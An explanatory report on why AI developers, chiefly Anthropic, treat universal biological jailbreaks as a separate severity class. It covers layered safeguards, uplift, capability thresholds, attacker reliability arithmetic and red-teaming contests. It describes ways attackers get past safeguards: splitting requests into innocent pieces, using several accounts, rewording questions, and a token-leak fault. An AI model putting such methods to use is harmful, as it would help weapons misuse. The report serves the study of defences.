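# Why universal biological jailbreaks are treated as a separate severity class

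## Jailbreaks, safeguards and biological uplift

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works for most or all of the harmful questions in a field, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few answers. AI companies and outside red teamers, specialists who attack models with permission to find their weaknesses, treat universal jailbreaks as a separate and more serious class of failure. They draw this distinction most sharply in biology, where the attacker they have in mind is a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that such a person would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so they would gain little from a single answer and much more from a method that keeps working.

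The accuracy of this account is open to dispute because it relies on guesses about how laboratory work goes wrong and how far the same person would get with only a search engine.

### One drawer or the whole cabinet

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn virology and genetics from their training text, and developers then train them to refuse requests that look dangerous. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak as text added around a forbidden request that tricks the model into answering. An early example, which users called "Do Anything Now", worked on almost any request, whether it concerned weapons, hacking or sexual content. CNAS therefore classes it as universal, and calls a method "nonuniversal" if it works on only one or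 a few prompts.

A universal biological jailbreak gets a model to answer any biological question its safeguards would normally block, while a narrow one works only for certain questions and leaves the attacker to find a new method for each of the others. An attacker who wants one specific answer gains nothing extra from a universal jailbreak if a narrow one already provides it. The universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker who needs answers to many different questions and doesn't know in advance what they will be.

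Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. CNAS considers only breadth, and its broadest jailbreaks work across subjects, while testers in biology usually care only about breadth within biology. Xander Davies ties the term to harmful processes that need many interactions with a model in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. He calls a universal jailbreak "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". His definition therefore also requires the information to be accurate. Some attacks get past the safeguards but leave the model's replies vague or wrong, so testers also look at capability preservation, which is how much of the unguarded model's accuracy and detail remains in the jailbroken answers.

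### The layers of safeguards

Refusal training, one of several barriers between a user and a harmful answer, is built into the model itself. Developers show the model examples of good replies, including refusals, and tune it to imitate them. People or other AI systems then choose between pairs of answers, and their choices serve as a reward signal in further training. Many developers also train the model on attacks that have fooled it or its predecessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in a 2025 brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a jailbreak can still reach it.

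How well refusal training performs in tests depends a good deal on who writes the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released in September, reports that Astra scores 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to the most severe biological prompts with no other safeguard running, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own high-risk prompts after the model's limited release, the model refused only 66% of them, while answering 99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the best systems refuse more than 90%. The gap between the OpenAI and SecureBio results probably comes partly from scoring, since OpenAI gives credit for safe partial answers while SecureBio looks for refusals, and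 partly from different views of what is hazardous. Averages also overstate how well a defence works against someone who can keep trying, so in its tests with persistent attackers OpenAI uses a stricter rule, under which the model passes only if all *n* of the attempts allowed fail.

A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads what the user sends or what the model writes and blocks text it scores as harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches on biology or another guarded subject and passes anything relevant to a slower "safety reasoner", which places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, a further classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it composes a reply and pauses the output while a second check runs. According to the Frontier Model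 Forum, users can get around such filters by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. The filters also block some legitimate scientists by mistake.

Monitoring works on a longer timescale. Automated systems and human reviewers check an account's history for signs that someone is assembling prohibited information piece by piece, even if no single prompt triggered a filter, and the company can then ban the account. This review comes too late to stop a single question, but it has many chances to catch a project that lasts for months, which is one practical reason developers worry less about a one-off failure. The difficulty is distinguishing a patient attacker from a doctoral student in virology without reading everyone's conversations.

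The last layer is vetted access, which relaxes restrictions for some users so that the company can keep them strict for everyone else. OpenAI has a programme that gives eligible life-science organisations some help the public version withholds, though monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories remain blocked. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have trusted-access schemes, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Irish Times article with text from the Financial Times. Anthropic also sends most biology and chemistry questions from its leading model, Fable, to an older model that it considers safer in those fields.

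Developers want these layers to fail independently, so OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes much the same layers for the Grok models. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak has to get through every layer repeatedly without losing the account. Developers invest more in guarding some subjects than others. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had chosen to guard, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. None of these layers protects a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) an attacker can download, since he can alter the weights to remove the guardrails.

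### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A forbidden answer may be correct but provide no uplift, because a criminal could have found the same information in a library. Suppose a beginner with a search engine completes a laboratory task 20% of the time, and a similar beginner who also has the model completes it 50% of the time. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If both succeed half the time, the uplift is zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

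Measured uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the internet as the natural baseline because it is the easiest alternative to reach. The company's trials compared people who had only internet access with people who also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Such a version, known as a helpful-only model, has no filters and has not been trained to refuse. It shows the most uplift a jailbreak could provide, though a real jailbreak may provide less, depending on how much of the model's capability it preserves.

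How much a jailbreak helps also depends on who uses it. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic describes uplift to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons, a baseline that doesn't fit a trained virologist. When SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model tended to discuss dangerous subjects conceptually and withhold practical detail. The testers judged that this probably limits the help to novices but may still be useful to experienced people, who can supply the detail themselves. The same leaked answer may therefore save an expert a month of work and give a beginner nothing, or the reverse.

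The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without them. A jailbreak of the safeguarded model would then provide little uplift, but the world would be no safer.

### Why developers single out biology

Anthropic found in July 2025 that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk. The company's main reason for focusing on this risk is the scale of the possible harm. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Anthropic adds that cheaper laboratory supplies and services have weakened some of the material obstacles, so lack of knowledge is now a larger share of the remaining barrier. It considers the scenario low-probability but high-impact.

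The work also consists of many steps that depend on one another. OpenAI states that it worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer, because it assumes that an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". A jailbreak's reliability therefore matters more here than in a crime that needs only one fact. If a project needs 20 correct answers and a jailbreak produces each one with an independent probability of 80%, the chance of getting all 20 right at the first attempt is about 1%. At 99%, the chance is about 82%. This example overstates the attacker's difficulty in one respect, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try again. But an attacker may not realize that a plausible answer is wrong, and a novice is the least able to notice.

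OpenAI treats tacit knowledge as one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. Biologists use the term for practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as knowing how a reaction should look at the right moment, and for tips that nobody writes into a protocol. If OpenAI is right, text alone may convey too little for even a perfect jailbreak to matter much, or a model that can diagnose a failed experiment may supply what textbooks leave out. A small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 found no uplift from Claude, but participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. The pilot had only eight people and fairly basic tasks, so it cannot settle the question.

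The dangerous knowledge is mostly medical knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. Developers can filter some of it out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum doubts that they can find all of it without making the model less useful for medicine, and models may infer what was removed. Developers therefore leave the knowledge in the model and rely on safeguards to restrict access to it. Tighter safeguards can also block legitimate biological work, a risk xAI rates as serious as that of aiding misuse.

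Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out in The Irish Times that researchers "can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", so no one can check the central fear directly. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy, also finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to real-world danger, given the practical barriers.

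### Capability thresholds and current models

Companies can't test the real event, so they use capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in a safety policy, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs proxy tests and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Companies often apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training work towards a weapon, though it did not claim that the model would do so.

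OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached its "High" level, which concerns helping novices with known threats. It bases this largely on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Because Astra refuses some questions, the company also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Expert-based threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
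| Errors in published protocols, open answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, open answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Each question on SecureBio's virology test offers four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored two and a half times that. The tacit-knowledge result is much less certain, because Astra exceeds the threshold only if it would have correctly answered more than six in ten of the questions it declined. On the published protocols, it scores below the experts even if every refusal counts as a correct answer.

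OpenAI reserves its higher level, "Critical", mainly for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests of biological prediction and design. These thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI says setting one was difficult for three of the four tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

SecureBio's independent results broadly agree. With OpenAI's production classifiers off, Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, but it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on a test of rare specialist knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored above every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's examiners, who included virologists and molecular biologists, still found that GPT-5.6 Sol needed human input because its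 judgement was limited. The best models now beat specialists on written questions, so a jailbreak is more useful than it was two years ago, but the scores don't measure how much of that ability a beginner could use in a laboratory.

Developers and governments have no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 when it proposed a framework for cybersecurity. Attempts to grade them raise three questions. The first is how many questions a method must get a model to answer before it counts as universal, which could be every item on a fixed list, most of them, or enough to take someone along a single route to a weapon. The second is how good the answers must be if a novice cannot tell a sound one from a plausible mistake. The third is how much the answers must help beyond what the same person could have managed without them.

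## Anthropic's 2025 argument for a separate class

Anthropic gave provisional answers on breadth and answer quality in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related abilities, but did not specify how robust. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as a requirement to find the likeliest ways a model could help someone build a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring protection against every route or safeguards that never fail, but rejected both readings as disproportionately burdensome. The argument for treating universal jailbreaks as a separate class is therefore about where to focus limited defensive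 effort, and a narrow jailbreak outside that class can still do harm.

### From a basic science degree to reliable access

Anthropic's argument starts with the attacker's level of expertise. A capability threshold then called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) triggered ASL-3. It covers models that can significantly help people "with basic STEM backgrounds" obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The company counts only the harm that AI adds beyond what the same person could have done with the tools of 2023, so newer models from competitors do not raise the baseline.

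Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion document, explains that the estimate is dozens of queries over weeks or months because the processes require knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have one or more bottleneck steps. Someone who fails at a bottleneck has to work out what went wrong before trying again, which a beginner can't do alone.

An attacker with that many questions needs reliable access, which requires a universal jailbreak when safeguards are in place. Anthropic states that its ASL-3 measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single facts that are already easy to find, although they may do so incidentally.

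Anthropic's reasoning is easy to follow but hard to check, because the company keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging attempts. It consulted Deloitte and SecureBio and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, but says no solid real-world statistics exist from which to calculate the risk. "Dozens of queries" is therefore an expert judgement, and an outsider cannot tell whether the experts meant 24 or 90. The number matters because the advantage of a universal jailbreak grows with the number of answers the attacker needs.

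### Two properties, both matters of degree

Anthropic is most concerned about what it calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Such a jailbreak works broadly within biology and preserves the model's capabilities, which Anthropic judges by how specific, detailed, helpful and correct the answers remain. In a small trial described in an Anthropic appendix, novices whose jailbreak got past the safeguards did no better than novices who had only the internet.

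The document is inconsistent about how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The summary describes a method that works for "the majority of questions within a domain", the threat model requires only that the strategy transfer across queries, and a public red-teaming challenge required answers to all eight questions on a list. These standards can give different results. A method that worked on 60% of questions would meet the majority standard, but an attacker who needed 40 answers would still lack 16 of them. For answer quality, Anthropic's automated tests used a more definite standard, requiring a reply to contain at least half the details that a helpful-only model gives. Depending on which details are missing, such a reply might be enough for a virologist but useless to a beginner.

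Anthropic writes that both properties lie on a "continuous spectrum", and that a jailbreak gives more uplift the broader it is and the more capability it preserves. If a project needs many answers, a smooth change in reliability can abruptly change an attacker's chance of success. This could justify a separate class even though there is no sharp boundary between a very good narrow jailbreak and a poor universal one.

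### Reliability over forty answers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs 40 correct answers, twice as many as in the earlier example, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A method that works 90% of the time has about a 1.5% chance (0.9 to the 40th power) of getting all 40 at the first attempt. A method that works 99% of the time has about a 67% chance, so the project goes from almost certain failure to probable success when reliability rises by nine percentage points.

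Retries weaken this result. If every failure is a visible refusal and nothing prevents another try, the 90% method needs about 44 requests on average to collect 40 answers, and the 99% method about 40. The attacker with the worse jailbreak loses an hour or so. Reliability matters again if refusals attract attention. The last column below uses another invented figure, a 5% chance after each refusal that the company bans the account and ends the project.

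| Success rate per request | All 40 at first attempt | Average requests with unlimited retries | Chance of finishing before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost zero | 80 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 44 | 80% |
| 99% | 67% | 40 | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the 90% method is nearly as dangerous as the 99% method, while the 50% method is much less dangerous. An attacker who can open a second account after a ban does better than the table shows.

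Wrong answers do more damage than refusals, because a novice may not notice them. Suppose that out of every 100 requests to the 90% method, eight bring a refusal and two bring a plausible mistake. The attacker repeats the refused requests but keeps the mistakes, and ends up with 40 correct answers about 42% of the time. If all ten failures were plausible mistakes, the chance would fall back to 1.5%. A failed experiment might expose some of the mistakes later, but only after the attacker has used up time and materials. So the case for a separate class depends heavily on capability preservation, and counting only how many questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer misses much of the danger.

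Failures in real systems are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 40 questions fall into four groups of ten, and each group has a 90% chance of succeeding as a whole and otherwise fails as a whole. The attacker then gets all 40 answers about 66% of the time, even without retries. Correlation helps the attacker in that case, but it hurts them if a classifier blocks the same four questions on every attempt. The method still averages 90%, but it never yields the full set, and retrying only adds refusals to the account's record. Two very different jailbreaks can therefore have the same average success rate, so a tester also needs to know whether the same questions fail each time.

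### The cost of starting again

The other advantage of a universal jailbreak is that the attacker has to develop it only once. In another invented example, a universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to develop and then 0.1 hours per question, while a narrow jailbreak takes six hours and works for only one question. Forty answers would take 54 hours with the universal jailbreak and 240 hours with narrow ones, but a single answer would take 50.1 hours with the universal jailbreak and six with a narrow one. At these rates, the universal jailbreak saves time only for an attacker with at least nine questions.

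The 50 hours are realistic, but the 0.1 hours are probably too low. In the public challenge, the few people who passed needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and even those who had already answered seven questions spent at least three more hours on the eighth. If the first 50 hours bring eight answers and each of the other 32 takes three hours, the total is 146 hours. That is still less than 240, but the universal route is now 1.6 times as fast, compared with 4.4 times under the invented figures. A jailbreak that needs three hours of adjustment per question falls between the two kinds, as one would expect if universality is a matter of degree.

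The calculation also assumes that the attacker develops the jailbreak. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak on a public forum skips the first 50 hours of work and, at 0.1 hours per question, gets 40 answers in four hours. A published narrow jailbreak helps only readers who need that particular answer.

### Where the premises are weakest

Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough, and against routes to a weapon that it has not focused on. It judges both less likely than the long project it describes, but is unsure how the likelihoods compare.

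The premise about length is the most doubtful. A non-expert might use a model briefly to draw up a plan that gives a large uplift, then carry it out over several months without further help. Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely this is, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It reasons that someone with weeks or months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice than from a brief exchange. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a brief exchange gives little help. Attackers who can't get months of advice past the safeguards will still use one good session if they can get it. Anthropic adds that this risk is lower because its classifiers also aim to block short requests and most jailbreaks degrade the model's answers, but it says it is harder to be sure how much lower.

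The argument also assumes that the attacker is a beginner. A trained biologist can supply the routine parts of a protocol and may want help with only three or four difficult points. On the invented figures above, that person would do better to make narrow jailbreaks than a universal one. Better models could shorten the list for beginners too, if one long reply can replace ten short ones. The attacker Anthropic describes is a novice in biology, but such a person or small group could still be skilled at manipulating chatbots.

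An attacker might also avoid jailbreaks and ask harmless-looking questions whose answers together advance the project. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but the report offers little direct evidence that they do. In automated tests, the classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial about planning an attack, and about 72% of SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic did not expect them to block all of the virology test, since it leaves out clearly hazardous material. The rest of the test is advanced virology that the classifiers allowed, which is useful to scientists but which a patient attacker might exploit.

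These doubts suggest that some narrow jailbreaks are more dangerous than the threat model implies, not that universal ones are less dangerous. This applies especially to a narrow jailbreak that yields a complete plan, or one that solves the single step on which an experienced person is stuck.

### Why public jailbreaks rank first

Anthropic lists seven ways in which someone might get sustained help from its models, and puts a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak at the top. By "publicly known" it means one that an ordinary internet search would turn up. The other routes are:

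- finding a universal jailbreak privately;
- buying one, for instance on a black market;
- abusing a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers;
- stealing the model's weights for private use;
- using an unguarded copy that a thief has made widely available;
- asking the harmless-looking questions described above.

Anthropic gives public jailbreaks priority mainly because they remove the need for skill. When it first committed to the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and in 2025 that was still true of most models that relied on refusal training without classifiers. Anthropic's immediate goal was to change this for its own models. It used known jailbreak techniques to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, producing 10,000 test examples, and its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. This is good evidence that the classifiers stop methods already in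 circulation, but weaker evidence that they would stop an unpublished one.

Anthropic ranks private jailbreaks lower because attackers compete with bounty hunters, paid testers and hobbyists who are looking for the same weaknesses. An attacker has to find a jailbreak well before they do, since Anthropic will try to fix it as soon as any of them reports or posts it. An attacker who buys one instead needs a seller who deals only with people who keep the secret, and the purchase adds a risk of detection. The argument is plausible as long as the searchers tend to find the same weaknesses. If there are many different weaknesses, a private jailbreak could keep working for months while bounty hunters report others. Anthropic doesn't estimate how often two people independently discover the same jailbreak.

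Anthropic also expects fewer people to look for jailbreaks, because its classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects. Most hobbyists have no reason to attack a filter that never blocks their requests, and a legitimate laboratory can apply for an exemption.

### Severity and the speed of repair

Once a jailbreak is public, the damage depends on how long it keeps working. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It weighs four factors when responding to a new jailbreak: whether the public knows of it, how universal and capability-preserving it is, what each possible fix would cost to build, and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. The first two measure severity, and the last two limit the company's response. A crude fix that blocks some legitimate biologists for a week would be justified for a public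 jailbreak that works across the whole field with little loss of quality, but not for a private one that gives degraded answers.

Anthropic responds to jailbreaks in two tiers. In the fast tier, it adjusts its classifiers without changing the system around them, which can often be done in one to ten days. The slow tier, for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness, takes weeks to months and may require the company to develop a new kind of defence.

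The availability estimate depends on most jailbreaks falling into the fast tier. In another invented example, a new public jailbreak appears every 30 days. If Anthropic closes each one in four days, a jailbreak is available about 13% of the time, which is within the company's range. If each one needs a three-week redesign, a jailbreak is available 70% of the time.

Anthropic has some evidence for this. It divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date, used language models to generate many variations on the attacks in the older half, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Both halves came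 from the same red-teaming data, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones, and Anthropic found a smaller benefit against unfamiliar types of attack.

Even under the favourable estimate, a jailbreak that works one day in ten will do much less to disrupt an attacker who saves up 40 questions and asks them all in one afternoon than one who has to ask about a new problem every few days. Fast repair protects best if the project generates its questions as it goes along, which is the same assumption about long, iterative work that Anthropic was least able to confirm.

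### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

The 2025 argument supported a rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed the threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and reassessing the model to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For weapons of known types, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research institute, counts this among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

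That recommendation includes the idea of a universal jailbreak, though not the phrase. Under it, a developer should show that its safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". "Reliably" roughly corresponds to breadth and answer quality, and "sustainably" to the weeks or months of the project. On this wording, a jailbreak that produces one alarming answer and then stops working would not show that the safeguards had failed.

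Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, keeps the term. Public, highly effective universal jailbreaks still have their own section in the analysis, the four factors that decide the response are unchanged, and the bug bounty still rewards universal methods most. The scope has narrowed to chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic considers access to materials the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear ones. Within that scope, Anthropic gives priority to biological agents with pandemic potential. It expects that an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

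Two conditions behind the 2025 argument have since changed. Anthropic now gives less weight to offline monitoring, the slower review of past conversations, because it did not find the results actionable enough. It therefore relies more on bounty hunters and threat-intelligence firms to learn when someone is quietly using a jailbreak. Exemptions have also grown, and a single large life-science company can have up to 10,000. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals who can show a need, which offsets part of the added risk.

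The system cards of 2026 use two thresholds:

| Threshold | Who gets help | Kind of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| CB-2 | Better-resourced teams with expert support | Novel weapons with the potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |

CB-1 is essentially the old CBRN-3 threshold for a narrower set of weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that this model had likely crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. It still described the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible", as it had in February. With Opus 4, the company had said only that it could not rule out such an ability, so there was reassurance in the possibility that the model was not capable enough as well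 as in the possibility that the safeguards would hold. A model that has likely crossed CB-1 mostly lacks the first reassurance, so a universal jailbreak that preserves its capabilities matters more.

CB-2 fits the 2025 argument less well. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Such a team might need only a handful of excellent answers, and on the cost figures above it would then do better with narrow jailbreaks. The policy still states that well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to "reliably" jailbreak the model, but it doesn't specify whether a single success on the decisive question would count.

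In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it reasonable to treat a model substituting for scarce expertise as the main scenario, but he worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. He also expects the company to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a release is pending. He does credit Anthropic with sensible release decisions so far. His objection applies to any severity class that its author can redefine.

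Anthropic's 2025 report said that if its output classifiers were ever down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat the outage as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak available, only worse. It expected such events to be rare. In August 2026 it disclosed that the biological classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It affected contractors rather than the general public, so the exposure was much smaller than that of a jailbreak on an open forum. But it lasted about eleven months, whereas Anthropic had projected that public jailbreaks would be available one day in every five to ten, and it was still going on when the company issued its February 2026 rating. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August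 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the disclosure, Anthropic then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

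## Anthropic's red-teaming contests

Anthropic's 2025 argument depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, and most of its evidence for this comes from contests that offered outsiders money to find one. Contestants attacked Claude models guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the core of the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic ran an invited contest in 2024 and a week-long public challenge in February 2025. In January 2026 it reported further rounds against newer classifiers.

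### How the classifiers learn and where they act

A Constitutional Classifier is a language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise forbidden content, using a written set of rules called a "constitution". The rules list forbidden and permitted subjects. The chemical version, for example, forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permits school chemistry.

AI models write most of the classifier's training examples, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A helpful-only model writes questions on each subject in the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The team then has the text translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. For the 2024 contest, the team also added attacks invented by a language model. Including examples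 of permitted subjects raised robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that is better at recognising harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more innocent users.

The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other estimated, after each token (a word or part of a word) of the model's reply, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and cut the reply off once the estimate passed a threshold. A user could therefore see the start of a harmful reply. In automated tests, harmful information got out this way in about 1% of jailbreak attempts.

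To cover a new subject, Anthropic writes a new constitution and generates new training data but keeps the rest of the method the same. This is the main reason we can learn anything about biology from a test on chemical weapons.

### Grading against an unguarded model

Anthropic decided whether an answer was harmful enough to count by comparing it with answers from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. The helpful-only model first answered the target question several times. A language model made a checklist, called a rubric, of the details that recurred in those answers, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. A language model then counted how many of these details appeared in the contestant's answer. In the first contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only average. The rubric for one question had 12 details and the helpful-only answers averaged 9.2,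 so five details were enough.

Rubric grading is an easy way to measure capability preservation, but it gives every detail equal weight, so an answer can pass without being dangerous or without including the one step on which the procedure depends. The highest-scoring reports in the first contest mostly gained their points by rewording questions until they looked innocent, or by drawing out very long replies that happened to contain many of the listed details. One answer scored eight out of 12 without mentioning the dangerous substance. Sharma and colleagues judged many such answers substantially less helpful than the unguarded model's, so the contest scores probably overstate what an attacker would have learned.

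### The invited contest of 2024

Anthropic ran the first contest through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, but it counts only 183 as active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. That makes 183 the better measure of how many people tested the system.

The contestants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. For most of the contest, contestants could resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

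Contestants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report had more than five qualifying answers. The most successful contestant had six, counting the best answers from all their reports.

The "over 3,000 hours" figure is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team counted the periods in which each person was sending queries and calibrated the result against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. People may overstate their hours, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

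The finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak depends on the pass mark. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Anthropic elsewhere describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on the majority of questions in a domain, and all nine might meet that standard. Some probably scored that high because of weaknesses in the grading, so nine is likely too many. Still, the contest supports only the narrower claim that nobody found a method that covered all ten questions.

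One report at first appeared to cover it. A fault in the software around the classifiers had let contestants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Anthropic discounted the report because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is a fair judgement of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the fault.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Robustness is much easier to achieve when a system refuses that much, and no company could sell such a product. The team then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. However, those prompts came from a fixed collection,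 which can't adapt to a defence as a person can.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate from the contest results how much the classifiers reduce risk. They imagined a project in which every step must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the attacker has a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance if the answer has half the detail. Based on the best contestant, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers would get full detail 60% of the time and half detail the rest. Over 50 steps, they estimate that the classifiers reduce the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. The result depends heavily on the number of steps. With only ten, the same assumptions reduce the chance of success from about 60% to about 7%, a factor of roughly eight. The team acknowledges that the model also leaves out the attacker's ability to notice a mistake and ask again.

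### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports about 3,700 hours of total effort and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Of the 339 people who beat the classifiers on the first question, six passed the seventh and four passed all eight. The success rate among everyone who tried must be lower than four in 339, because the 339 excludes people who failed the first question.

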